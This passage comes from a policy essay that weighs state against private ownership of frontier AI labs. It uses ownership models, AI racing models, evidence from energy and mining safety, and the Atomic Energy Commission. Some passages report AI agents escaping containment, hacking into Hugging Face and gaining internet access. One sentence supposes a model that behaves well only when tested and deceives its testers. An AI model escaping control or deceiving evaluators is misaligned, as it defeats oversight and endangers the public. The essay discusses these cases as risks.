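Under private ownership, c′(e) = 2/√e = 1 gives e = 4, and β′(i)/2 = 1/√i = 1 gives i = 1. The cuts save 8 and do 2θ of harm, the research is worth 4, and the effort costs 5, so the net surplus is 7 − 2θ.

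Under public ownership, the first condition becomes (4 − θ)/(8√e) = 1, so √e = (4 − θ)/8. The cuts are then worth (4 − θ)²/8 and cost (4 − θ)²/64 in effort, which leaves 7(4 − θ)²/64. The second condition gives i = 1/4, so the research is worth 2 and costs 0.25. The net surplus is 1.75 + 7(4 − θ)²/64.

| θ | Harm per dollar saved | Surplus, private | Surplus, public | Change in safety, private | Change in safety, public |
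|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 7 | 3.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 25 cents | 5 | 2.73 | 2 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 50 cents | 3 | 2.19 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 75 cents | 1 | 1.86 | −2 | 1.63 |
| 4 | $1 | −1 | 1.75 | −4 | 2 |

Public ownership gives the larger surplus only when θ exceeds about 2.5, meaning that each dollar saved causes more than about 63 cents of harm. But surplus includes the money saved, and the question here is about safety. The last two columns show the value of the safety research minus the harm from the cuts, and by that measure public ownership is safer when θ is above about 1.2. Between 1.2 and 2.5, a public owner is safer but society as a whole is worse off. Below 1.2, the private company is both cheaper and safer because it does so much more safety research.

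These thresholds depend heavily on λ. If the public manager is irreplaceable (λ = 1), public ownership gives the larger surplus once θ reaches 1.33 and is safer whenever cost cuts do any harm. If the manager is completely replaceable, the surplus threshold rises to 3.5. So a state laboratory that gave its safety researchers no credit for their ideas could lose most of its advantage.

In the example, good regulation lowers θ. When a rule bans a dangerous shortcut, the private manager can no longer take it, and θ measures only the harm from the shortcuts that remain. This moves θ toward the range where private ownership does better. The case for a public owner is therefore strongest for dangers that regulators can't yet describe well enough to ban, and frontier AI has many such dangers.

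### How far a frontier laboratory resembles a prison

Hart and colleagues admit that the evidence from prisons is thin, but it fits the mechanism. Private prisons in the United States were perhaps 10% cheaper per prisoner, mainly because they paid guards less. Tennessee compared one private prison with two public ones over fifteen months and counted 214 injuries to prisoners and staff in the private one, compared with 21 and 51 in the public ones. The state played down the difference because the prisons may have reported injuries differently.

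A worse case was an immigration detention center in New Jersey run by ESMOR, a company that won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. It hired people who had guarded goods in warehouses, and it broke the contract's training requirements. When a riot began in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The immigration service could have enforced the contract but didn't fully do so. A better contract would have helped only partly, since the company was already violating the one it had.

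A prison's only customer is the government, which can pay for an improvement, while an AI company sells to millions of people. Hart and colleagues point out that when customers can judge quality and go elsewhere, competition gives a private firm the right incentives, so no public owner is needed. That applies to wrong answers and broken software, which customers can notice. But customers can't tell whether a company guards its weights well, and a stolen model would mostly hurt people who aren't its customers.

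If nobody pays the private manager in the example for safety research, i falls to zero and the private surplus drops to 4 − 2θ. Public ownership then does better once θ passes about 0.43 instead of 2.5. Real companies are less extreme, since they fund a good deal of safety research that no customer asked for, out of conviction, fear of lawsuits or concern for their reputation. But the private manager in the example owns the firm, while a researcher at Google keeps only a small share of what a safety idea is worth to the company. The private advantage in safety research is therefore probably smaller than the original example implies.

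The model also leaves out the worst cases. Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings, so θ can't exceed 4 in the example. The skipped tests described earlier saved $1 billion and did $5 billion of expected harm, which would make θ equal to 20. A public manager who had to account for that harm would not skip the tests, but a private company would unless somebody stopped it. The government could pay the company to drop the plan, but under the model's bargaining rule the company would then profit from thinking up dangerous shortcuts. If the government never learned of the plan, the public would bear the harm. For catastrophic risks, the case for a well-meaning public owner is therefore stronger than it is in the model.

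Frontier AI resembles both weapons making and the armed forces, and Hart and colleagues favor private ownership for the first but public ownership for the second. They favor private weapons makers because innovation matters a great deal in weapons design and a buyer can test a missile against a written specification. But they want the armed forces to be public because a private owner of nuclear weapons could extort the country. A government that suspects a general can dismiss him at once, but it would have to wait for a private army to break its contract before it could act.

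A frontier developer both designs a model and runs it. The argument for private weapons makers applies only partly here, because nobody can yet write a specification that guarantees a model will behave as intended. The argument about armed forces applies mainly to whoever holds and operates the weights. Together, these arguments point toward private research with public control over running the most dangerous models. That arrangement is closer to Aschenbrenner's proposal, which relies on defense contractors, than to Sanders's, which relies on shares.

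### Racing

Hart and colleagues' model has only one provider. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

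A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − r, where r is what the paper calls enmity. At r = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at r = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × r to that team, so it gains εsr/μ. But the cut also adds danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(rn), capped at 1.

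With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, five teams each choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. It falls to 50% with two teams and to zero with one. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 60% for five teams and to zero for two. These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows μ or r for real developers and the 2026 race has no single finish line. Still, it is plausible that developers take more care when there are fewer of them and they are less hostile to each other.

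The teams in this model suffer from a disaster as much as anyone, and they still race. So an owner that took the full harm into account would also skimp on safety if it feared its rivals enough. A state that bought one of five laboratories would still have four rivals, and it might well dislike them, particularly the foreign ones, more than a company does. Public ownership reduces racing only when one owner controls several competitors, so that there are fewer separate teams or less reason for enmity between them.

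Sanders's U.S. Senate bill would create nearly that position, but its ban on coordinating rival companies may prevent the gain. The ban covers any use of votes that "coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating" their competitive conduct, and companies ordinarily compete on release dates. The commission that votes the government's shares could therefore break the rule unintentionally, for example by voting separately at two companies for the same delay.

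The commission could still vote for caution at one company at a time, but in the racing model this mostly lets another company win. It might even make matters slightly worse, because the bill would have the commission publish its votes at each company every quarter, along with what each vote was about. Rivals would then learn a little more about one another while still competing. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities raises the danger. With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the risk of disaster rises from 50% when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, to 67% when both teams know both.

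There is a good reason for the bar, since owners who coordinate competing firms usually do it to raise prices. The American Action Forum points out that the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, already forbids one person to be a director of two competitors. Congress could avoid the problem by ordering every developer to observe the same delay, which would not require the government to own any of them.

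A state could instead enter the race with its own laboratory. *Regulating Innovative Activity* (Delbono and Denicolò, working paper 1991, published 1993) studies two firms racing for an invention when the winner takes all the profit. Two private firms spend too much, because they duplicate each other's work in the hope of being first. If one is a public firm that aims at social welfare, both spend less. The invention comes later on average, but society is better off.

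The benefit in Delbono and Denicolò's model comes from ending wasteful duplication, not from preventing accidents. The model is therefore weak support for slowing AI down this way to make it safer, even though no company would have to be nationalized. The result also depends on strong patents. When imitation is easy, private firms spend too little because each would rather wait and copy, as Poyago-Theotoky explains in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, a survey of research on markets where public and private firms compete. A public firm is useful in that case because it invests anyway.

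AI developers copy one another fairly quickly, as the short lag between leading models and open-weight ones shows, so a public laboratory might speed up progress in capabilities instead of slowing it. Faster progress in safety research would be welcome, however. Every company has a reason to let others pay to develop methods for testing models, because a method is easy to copy once someone publishes it. A public laboratory could do much of this work with access to private models, without owning them.

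### What the American government has wanted so far

None of these models is evidence that a public owner would care more about safety, because those with a public owner assume that it would. In Hart and colleagues' main model, the official acts perfectly on society's behalf, and Poyago-Theotoky defines a public firm as one that aims to maximize some notion of social welfare.

Hart and colleagues briefly relax the assumption. A corrupt politician privatizes too much, because a company will pay a larger bribe than a future public manager would. A politician who wants to reward unions keeps too much in public hands, and may even produce too much quality by hiring more people than the work needs. An overstaffed safety team would be fairly harmless. But a government that owned a frontier model would face stronger pressures from military advantage, revenue and the next election, which Hart and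 colleagues do not model.

Politicians disagree about which motives would guide a public owner. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sanders expects a government with shares to block decisions that could harm Americans. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, expects "corporate-government fusion" and AI turned against conservatives. Trump suggested another motive when he said of a possible partnership with the companies that if Americans benefit from AI's success, "they're going to like it better". A government that took shares partly to make AI popular would have less reason to draw attention to its dangers. Sanders and Sacks could both be right about different administrations, and a law that transfers ownership would probably outlast the administration that passed it.

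The best evidence so far is a dispute in which the government was a customer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused any restrictions. In February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Grogan, the designation relied on two laws, one on defense procurement and one on the security of federal technology purchases, and shut Anthropic out of government contracts.

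The government has a serious argument, since voters can remove the officials who decide how the country fights but not the people who write a company's usage policy. Grogan describes the official position as a refusal to leave national-security AI to the discretion of private companies with their own policies and financial limits. A supplier that can change or withdraw its model might also do so in the middle of an operation. In Anthropic's favor, a developer knows better than its customers how its model fails, and has good reason to keep it out of work where a failure could kill someone. Suppliers also normally set their own terms of sale, and the government could have bought from someone else without punishing Anthropic.

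Courts have disagreed about the government's designations of Anthropic. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

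Hart and colleagues' theory explains this dispute rather well. They argue that a government should conduct foreign policy itself, because its needs change in ways no contract can foresee and a private contractor could demand payment for every change. The Pentagon likewise wanted freedom to use Claude in ways Anthropic would not agree to. Public ownership would have provided that freedom, which Hart and colleagues count as an advantage, but it would also have removed a safeguard, since Anthropic's two limits would have applied only if the state chose to adopt them.

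The administration was more cautious than the companies about other people's use of the models, but less cautious about its own. In June 2026 it got OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 and made Anthropic keep its best models away from foreign nationals. This is one administration over a few months, and the Pentagon is not the whole government. But if those preferences carried over to ownership, a public owner would probably try harder than a private one to prevent theft and outside misuse, and less hard to prevent abuse by whoever holds the model. There is less evidence about how a public owner would treat loss of control, which played little part in either episode.

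### The pauses of 2026

Private owners have shown more restraint than we would expect from the simple incentive argument. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). From September 20 to October 1, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

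Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

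OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of good motives than Anthropic's. OpenAI first paused after its models hacked into Hugging Face in July, and again after another failure of containment, so an owner who cared only about lawsuits might have done the same. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. Anthropic has commercial reasons to look careful because it sells itself that way, but a six-week delay is a real sacrifice in this market. Such restraint may not last. Ma reported in June that both companies were looking toward selling shares to the public later in the year, and new shareholders may be less patient with delays.

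The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic can also use the six weeks to improve its security, whatever its rivals do. But the estimate suggests that even a developer with excellent motives can't slow the race much alone, because smaller-scale research continued at Anthropic and no other developer had to delay training. If the government had owned Anthropic and ordered the same delay, it would have postponed dangerous capabilities by the same two to three days.

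## Are state-owned energy plants run more safely?

The second premise is that a public owner runs dangerous systems more safely, whatever its intentions. Governments have almost no record of running frontier AI laboratories, so evidence must come from other industries. Energy is probably the most useful industry to compare, because governments and companies run the same kinds of plants, often in the same country and under the same safety rules.

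### Public and private plants under the same law

American pollution law applies to both city-owned and company-owned power plants, which let Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compare the two in *When Governments Regulate Governments*. They expected the public plants to do worse because a company can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a public manager has to win political support for the spending. Regulators are also less inclined to punish a fellow public body.

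Their data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. For each year, they recorded whether a facility had broken the Clean Air Act and whether regulators had classed it as a high-priority violator, which usually means it failed to meet pollution standards, often persistently. They then estimated the effect of public ownership, controlling for the state, the year, the facility's record in the previous year, whether it was a major source of pollution, and economic conditions in the surrounding county.

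Public facilities were 9% more likely than similar private ones to be in violation and 20% more likely to be high-priority violators. Only about 11% of facilities broke the rules in a given year, and about 5% were high-priority violators, so each relative difference amounts to roughly one percentage point.

Konisky and Teodoro also compared 4,277 drinking-water utilities between 2010 and 2013. The public ones had 14% more health violations, such as exceeding a limit on contaminants, and 29% more monitoring violations, such as failing to take samples on time or to report the results. Konisky and Teodoro consider monitoring violations the better sign of how well a utility is managed, because polluted source water can cause a health violation no matter who owns the utility. Monitoring violations are also the closer parallel to an AI laboratory skipping its tests.

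These figures have several limitations. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, not just power plants and hospitals, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The 9% and 20% figures combine power plants with hospitals, so neither is an estimate for power plants alone. And of the 346 public power plants, local governments owned 302 and the federal government only 15. A town may be unable to afford a new filter, so these plants are a poor guide to how a national AI laboratory funded by Congress would behave.

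Regulators fined public violators of the Clean Air Act about 20% less often than private ones. The other differences in enforcement could have been due to chance. Konisky warned in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* against treating the results as a simple argument for privatization, which can reduce accountability in other ways. Teodoro and Konisky (2015) suggest in *Environmental Regulation* that subsidies could help if the main problem is that public managers struggle to raise money for compliance. A public AI laboratory with a protected safety budget might avoid much of this problem.

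Evidence on water pollution is more favorable to public owners. The University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarizes a study by the economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson of 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states from 1997 to 2016. Municipal sewage plants exceeded their discharge limits more often than private facilities, but the 441 other government-owned facilities, including hospitals and power plants, exceeded theirs less often. Government-owned facilities also committed fewer violations after regulators took action against them, while Earnhart and Jacobson found no significant effect on private ones.

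Earnhart and Jacobson suggest that forces beyond a manager's control explain part of the sewage plants' record, which is plausible because a plant can't control what flows into it. They also suggest that public managers may respond to motives other than money. That would be an advantage for a public AI laboratory, whose managers would have no shares to protect. However, Earnhart and Jacobson's private group covered all sectors, so some of the difference may come from comparing public hospitals with private factories.

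The two studies also disagree about monitoring and reporting. Konisky and Teodoro found public water utilities worse at monitoring, but Earnhart and Jacobson found municipal sewage plants much more diligent about reporting than private facilities. Regulators also took action against those sewage plants more often than against private facilities, though they gave less attention to the other government sites. An earlier study of drinking water by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro read its detailed results as broadly consistent with their own. Public ownership seems to have a modest effect on compliance, and the direction of that effect depends on the type of facility.

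### Reactors that changed hands

Following the same plants through a change of owner is a better test than comparing different plants, which may differ in other ways. After many states deregulated their electricity markets, utilities sold 48 of America's 103 nuclear reactors to independent producers between 1999 and 2007. These companies sold power at market prices, and some policymakers feared they would neglect safety to save money.

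Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with a method called difference-in-differences. Simply comparing the sold reactors before and after the sale would be misleading, because nuclear safety was changing across the whole country. The method therefore subtracts the change at the reactors that were not sold:

effect of sale = (sold, after − sold, before) − (unsold, after − unsold, before)

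Suppose, with invented numbers, that emergency shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the sold reactors and from 0.9 to 0.6 at the others. The sold reactors improved by 0.5, but 0.3 of that would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the sale is 0.2 fewer shutdowns a year. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sales. That assumption is fairly plausible here, because state policy strongly influenced which reactors were sold. It would be much less plausible if utilities had chosen their worst reactors to sell.

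Every measure of safety that Hausman used improved at the sold reactors relative to the others: unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. The size of the improvement is uncertain because such events are infrequent, and Hausman describes the estimates as noisy. An early draft by Davis and Wolfram, who studied the same sales, also found fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. Their result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.09), but was precise enough to rule out an increase of more than 5%.

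The improvement may be smaller than Hausman thought. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting perceived problems in the data and methods. The effect shrank considerably, and it was no longer significant when 2008 and 2009 were left out. Hausman (2019) replied briefly in the same journal, in *Comment*. It seems safest to conclude that the sales did not make the reactors noticeably more dangerous and may have made them somewhat safer.

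The gain in output is better established. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and the mergers that accompanied it raised the reactors' operating performance by 10%, mainly by shortening outages. Owners had more reason to keep reactors running after deregulation because an independent producer earned money only when its reactor ran, while a regulated utility could charge rates that covered its costs and a return on its investment almost regardless of how well the reactor ran. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a 2,000-megawatt plant loses $120,000 of revenue for every hour it is down. It saves very little during that hour, since fuel costs about $7 per megawatt-hour and the plant still has to pay its staff.

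This gives the owner a reason to maintain the plant well, because many of the faults that endanger a reactor also shut it down. But when a fault doesn't stop the plant from running, the owner might postpone the repair to avoid losing a week's sales. Hausman thinks the good results depended on a strong regulator that could close an unsafe plant, which makes ignoring a fault expensive. She also warns that the owner of a plant near the end of its life may skip repairs because few future profits are left to protect.

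Regulation itself seems to affect safety, though the evidence is a correlation. In *Uranium Triangle* (2022), Benson finds that reactors with longer reviews before their operating license later had fewer reportable safety events, even after controlling for many other differences between reactors.

Most of the companies that sold reactors were already private, so the sales don't test private ownership against public, though they are often cited as evidence that private ownership is better. Karney's *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) describes the sellers as regulated, investor-owned utilities. The sales therefore allow a comparison between two kinds of private company, one with a strong reason to keep its plant running and one with a weak reason.

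The reactor findings are still relevant to public ownership because a state laboratory on a fixed annual budget would be like the regulated utility in that its income would hardly depend on how well it worked. Markiewicz, Rose and Wolfram found in *Do Markets Reduce Costs?* that publicly owned American power plants, which the market reforms largely left alone, gained least in efficiency during those years. That result concerns costs, not safety. But if good maintenance improved both costs and safety at the reactors, a public owner would need some other way to reward it.

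### Coal mines in China

The most striking figures in favor of state ownership come from Chinese coal mining. Official statistics for 2004 show just under one miner death per million tonnes of coal in the large "key" state mines, about 2.8 in state mines under local governments, and almost 6 in township and village mines. In *Regulating Death at Coalmines* (2006), Wang judges the large state mines to be as safe as those in advanced countries and regards the small private or illegal mines as death traps.

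The small mines differed in almost every way that affects safety. Most of the individually owned ones had fewer than ten workers, and many lacked a license or adequate ventilation. According to World Coal's *China claims coal mine deaths down to record low*, the head of China's work-safety agency said that about 95% of the largest mines used robotic equipment, while small and medium-sized mines still relied on manual labor. That describes a later period, but large mines very likely had better equipment in 2004 too. The government also had some control over safety in the large state mines but virtually none over small private ones, according to a hearing record of the U.S. Congress (2005).

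Measuring deaths per tonne exaggerates how much safer mechanised mines are for workers. If two mines each employ 1,000 workers and one worker dies at each mine every year, a miner faces the same danger in both. But if the first uses machines to produce 5 million tonnes a year and the second produces 0.5 million by hand, their death rates are 0.2 and 2 per million tonnes, which makes the first look ten times safer.

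The official categories also don't separate public from private owners very well, because townships and villages, the lowest levels of local government and community, owned some of the small mines. Local state mines had about three times the death rate of key state mines, although the state owned both. Something other than ownership must explain that gap, and size, equipment and money are the obvious candidates.

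State ownership also failed to protect safety when the state's priorities changed. In the 1980s the central government wanted more coal and encouraged almost anyone to dig for it. The number of township and village mines grew from around 10,000 in 1980 to over 100,000 in 1991. Competition from these mines and the loss of subsidies forced the state mines to cut costs. Wang reports that managers became more concerned with the market than with safety procedures, even at key state mines with excellent records. The state still owned those mines, but it had given their managers much the same incentives as a private owner would have.

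The Chinese government closed more than 50,000 small coal mines between 1997 and 2001 and strengthened its inspections. In *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, Wright (2021) considers it almost certain that the improvement in official figures since 2003 reflects real progress. Wright attributes this progress partly to state policy and partly to economic development and changes in the labor market.

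American coal mines, which are privately owned, had 0.03 deaths per million tonnes in 2004, about a hundredth of China's national rate of 3.08. More machinery and more surface mining account for some of the difference. But American mines were far deadlier earlier in the twentieth century, and Wang notes that their safety improved especially sharply after a stricter federal law took effect in 1978. The Chinese figures are good evidence that a large state mine is safer than a tiny private one that nobody inspects. Frontier AI companies are large, rich and easy to find, so large private mines under strict inspection are a more relevant comparison, and the case for state ownership looks much weaker against them.

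### Six major accidents

People who argue about ownership often cite famous disasters, and each side has many examples. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which appears twice below, is a power company owned by the US federal government.

| Accident | Owner or operator | Immediate cause | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, 1975 | TVA, public | A worker checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire | Damage to more than 1,600 cables; no deaths |
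| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Metropolitan Edison, private | A valve stuck open and operators misread the situation | Partial meltdown; little radiation escaped |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet state | A badly run test on a reactor with a dangerous design | About 30 early deaths; probably thousands of later ones from cancer |
| Kingston, 2008 | TVA, public | A dike holding wet coal ash collapsed | Over a billion gallons of sludge; a cleanup costing more than $1 billion |
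| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | BP, private, using a rig owned by Transocean | An oil well blew out | 11 deaths and a vast oil spill |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), private | A tsunami cut off power for cooling | Three meltdowns and a mass evacuation |

Three of these accidents happened under public owners and three under private ones, but that count is meaningless because a different choice of accidents would change it. A fair comparison would account for how many plants each kind of owner ran and for how long, and would compare plants with similar technology. Chernobyl's reactor could surge in power when it lost cooling water, and it lacked the strong containment building of most Western plants. Both flaws reflect decisions by the Soviet state, but other states, of which France is the best-known example, have owned reactors for decades without making those decisions.

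Chernobyl was state-owned and Three Mile Island was private, but before both accidents, somebody knew about a danger that the operators didn't. Soviet officials learned in 1983, from tests at another plant, that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power, and they failed to make sure that the operators at Chernobyl understood this. At Three Mile Island, the operators had no clear warning that a valve like the one that failed there had stuck open in 1977 at Davis-Besse, another private plant. Secrecy was much worse in the Soviet case.

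TEPCO, the private utility that ran the Fukushima plant, calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could exceed 15 meters, well above what the plant's defenses could handle, but did not act on the estimate. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) puts the damage at $166 billion, with at least 573 immediate deaths from the evacuation. The Onagawa plant, owned by another private utility, Tohoku Electric, was closer to the earthquake but shut down safely, largely because it stood on higher ground. Private ownership therefore can't explain why only Fukushima failed.

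Even with a complete list of accidents, the effect of ownership would be hard to measure, because serious accidents are so rare. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, estimates a rate of 0.002 to 0.003 nuclear incidents and accidents per plant per year. Suppose that 100 public and 100 private plants each run for ten years, and that one group has twice the rate of the other, 0.005 instead of 0.0025. We would expect five events in the more dangerous group and 2.5 in the other. If events occur independently, there is still a 23% chance that the more dangerous group has no more events than the safer one. The records are also incomplete, and only 40% of the events in the paper's database have a score on the official international severity scale.

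### From power plants to AI laboratories

Researchers can measure safety in power plants because small faults are common and roughly comparable. Unexpected reactor shutdowns are easy to identify, and researchers can compare dozens of similar reactors over many years. Frontier AI has only a few developers, their models change every few months, and the failures people fear most have not happened or have been mild. A difference-in-differences study of a nationalized AI company would have one company in the treated group and perhaps two or three in the comparison group.

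AI companies do have smaller, countable failures, such as escapes from test environments or successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards. But interpreting a count requires an agreed definition and some measure of the underlying activity. California's lawsuit alleges more than 80 escapes by OpenAI's agents. It is hard to say whether that is a bad record without knowing how many agents OpenAI ran and what a rival would have counted as an escape. The more careful company might even report more escapes because it looks harder for them. Nuclear power has a version of this problem, since managers declare safety events to the authorities themselves (Bizet, 2017). However, an AI agent that briefly reaches the internet is much easier to miss than a reactor that stops producing electricity.

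Fewer small failures might not mean a lower risk of disaster. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) finds that safety improvements at nuclear sites made incidents less frequent but did not significantly change how severity was distributed among those that still occurred. The improvements were worthwhile, because fewer incidents means fewer chances for a catastrophe. But an owner who is good at preventing ordinary faults may be no better at stopping a rare one from growing, and the link between these two abilities is even less certain in AI. A model that had learned to behave well whenever it was tested would show few small failures before it caused a very large one.

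The financial incentive that probably helped at the reactors is also weaker in AI, because a company can keep selling a model after someone copies its weights, or while a more advanced version deceives the company's own testers. A regulator that could halt sales could make such failures expensive, much as the power to close a reactor does. The same threat would probably have less effect on a state laboratory whose budget did not depend on whether anyone could use its models.

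## What happens when the state regulates itself

A state laboratory would still need outsiders who could find its mistakes and stop its work. The third premise is that a public owner would stay subject to such checks, but two separate problems can weaken them. Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the companies it regulates instead of the public. Bribes can cause it, but so can dependence, for example when a regulator gets most of its information from the companies or its staff hope to work for them later. An owner-regulator conflict arises when the same officials are responsible for both making a project succeed and judging its safety. Those officials already want the project to go ahead, so nobody has to bribe or lobby them.

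Public ownership would probably reduce regulatory capture, since it removes the shareholders who profit from weak rules and pay for lobbying. But the state would have a conflict of interest as both owner and regulator unless the law placed the regulator outside the laboratory's chain of command.

### Political connections and worker deaths

Regulatory capture can lead to deaths. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) studied publicly traded Chinese companies in industries such as chemicals, construction and coal from 2008 to 2013. They called a company connected if its chief executive or another top manager had held a high-level government post. Each year 0.084 workers per 1,000 died at connected companies, compared with 0.024 at the others, according to *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic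 Research. In their preferred analysis, Fisman and Wang found that the death rate at connected companies was two to three times the rate elsewhere. The pattern also appeared within the same company as connected managers came and went, so it doesn't just reflect some companies doing more dangerous work.

The connections seem to have worked by keeping inspectors away. Fisman and Wang found no public report of a major safety audit at any connected company, while the rate at comparable unconnected companies was just under 5%. Connected companies lost this protection after a fatal accident. Their share prices fell by as much as 9% relative to others over the next 30 trading days, and they were less likely to employ connected executives in the following year. Correction after an accident is much less useful in AI, where the first serious accident could be the catastrophe that inspections were meant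 to prevent.

Fisman and Wang explain their results with a model in which an official weighs the trouble of inspecting a company against the damage a fatal accident would do to their career. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping an inspection does 3 units of expected damage to the official's career. Inspecting an ordinary company is 1 unit of trouble, but inspecting a connected one is 4, because its managers have powerful friends. The official inspects only the ordinary company. If a new rule makes promotion depend on safety and raises the expected damage to 5, the official inspects both, and safety improves only at the connected company.

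Several provinces introduced promotion rules like this, and deaths did fall mainly at connected companies. The evidence is only suggestive, because neither the connections nor the rules were assigned at random. Officials can also meet a target by changing the numbers, and later research found that provinces' reported deaths were just below their official ceilings suspiciously often.

A state laboratory would be very well connected, since ministers would appoint its managers and the ministers' own reputations would depend on the laboratory. Fisman and Wang's results barely changed when they controlled for state ownership, which suggests that managers' personal ties mattered whether or not the state owned the company. So public ownership might remove the lobbyists but leave inspectors just as reluctant to upset powerful people.

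### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the AEC to continue making weapons, promote commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that these jobs proved incompatible within one agency. They wrote as historians at the agency that later took over regulation, but their account is fairly sympathetic to the AEC.

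An early test came in January 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. The site was on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's committee of outside experts advised that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

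The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the experts' report. In August it approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before running the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance, who voted in favor, said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The commissioners wanted the reactor at least as much as the utilities did, partly because Congress was pressing them to show progress, so this was not regulatory capture in the usual sense. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the AEC to publish the committee's reports on licensing cases and to hold public hearings on reactor applications.

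The conflict also affected research. By 1967 the AEC knew that a reactor's containment building might not hold if the core lost its cooling water and melted, so public safety depended heavily on emergency cooling. But it moved money from tests of emergency cooling to the development of breeder reactors. When researchers in Idaho ran small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency water escaped through the simulated leak without reaching the core. The model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real reactor, so the tests did not show that real systems would fail. The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and withheld them even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, the agency was asking President Nixon to support the breeder program, and utilities were demanding faster licenses.

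Public hearings on the cooling rules took 135 days and led to what Walker and Wellock call small but important revisions. The AEC's technical judgment had therefore not been terrible. It had imposed many strict requirements against the industry's wishes, and its regulatory staff took the failed tests seriously. The trouble was that outsiders could no longer tell whether its assurances reflected the evidence or its plans for the industry.

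The AEC also gave regulation less money and staff than its other work. A report on the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished". In 1969 the division received $9 million of the $239 million that the AEC spent on developing and regulating civilian reactors, or 3.8%. Its share had risen to 14% by 1974, but it still had only 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 staff.

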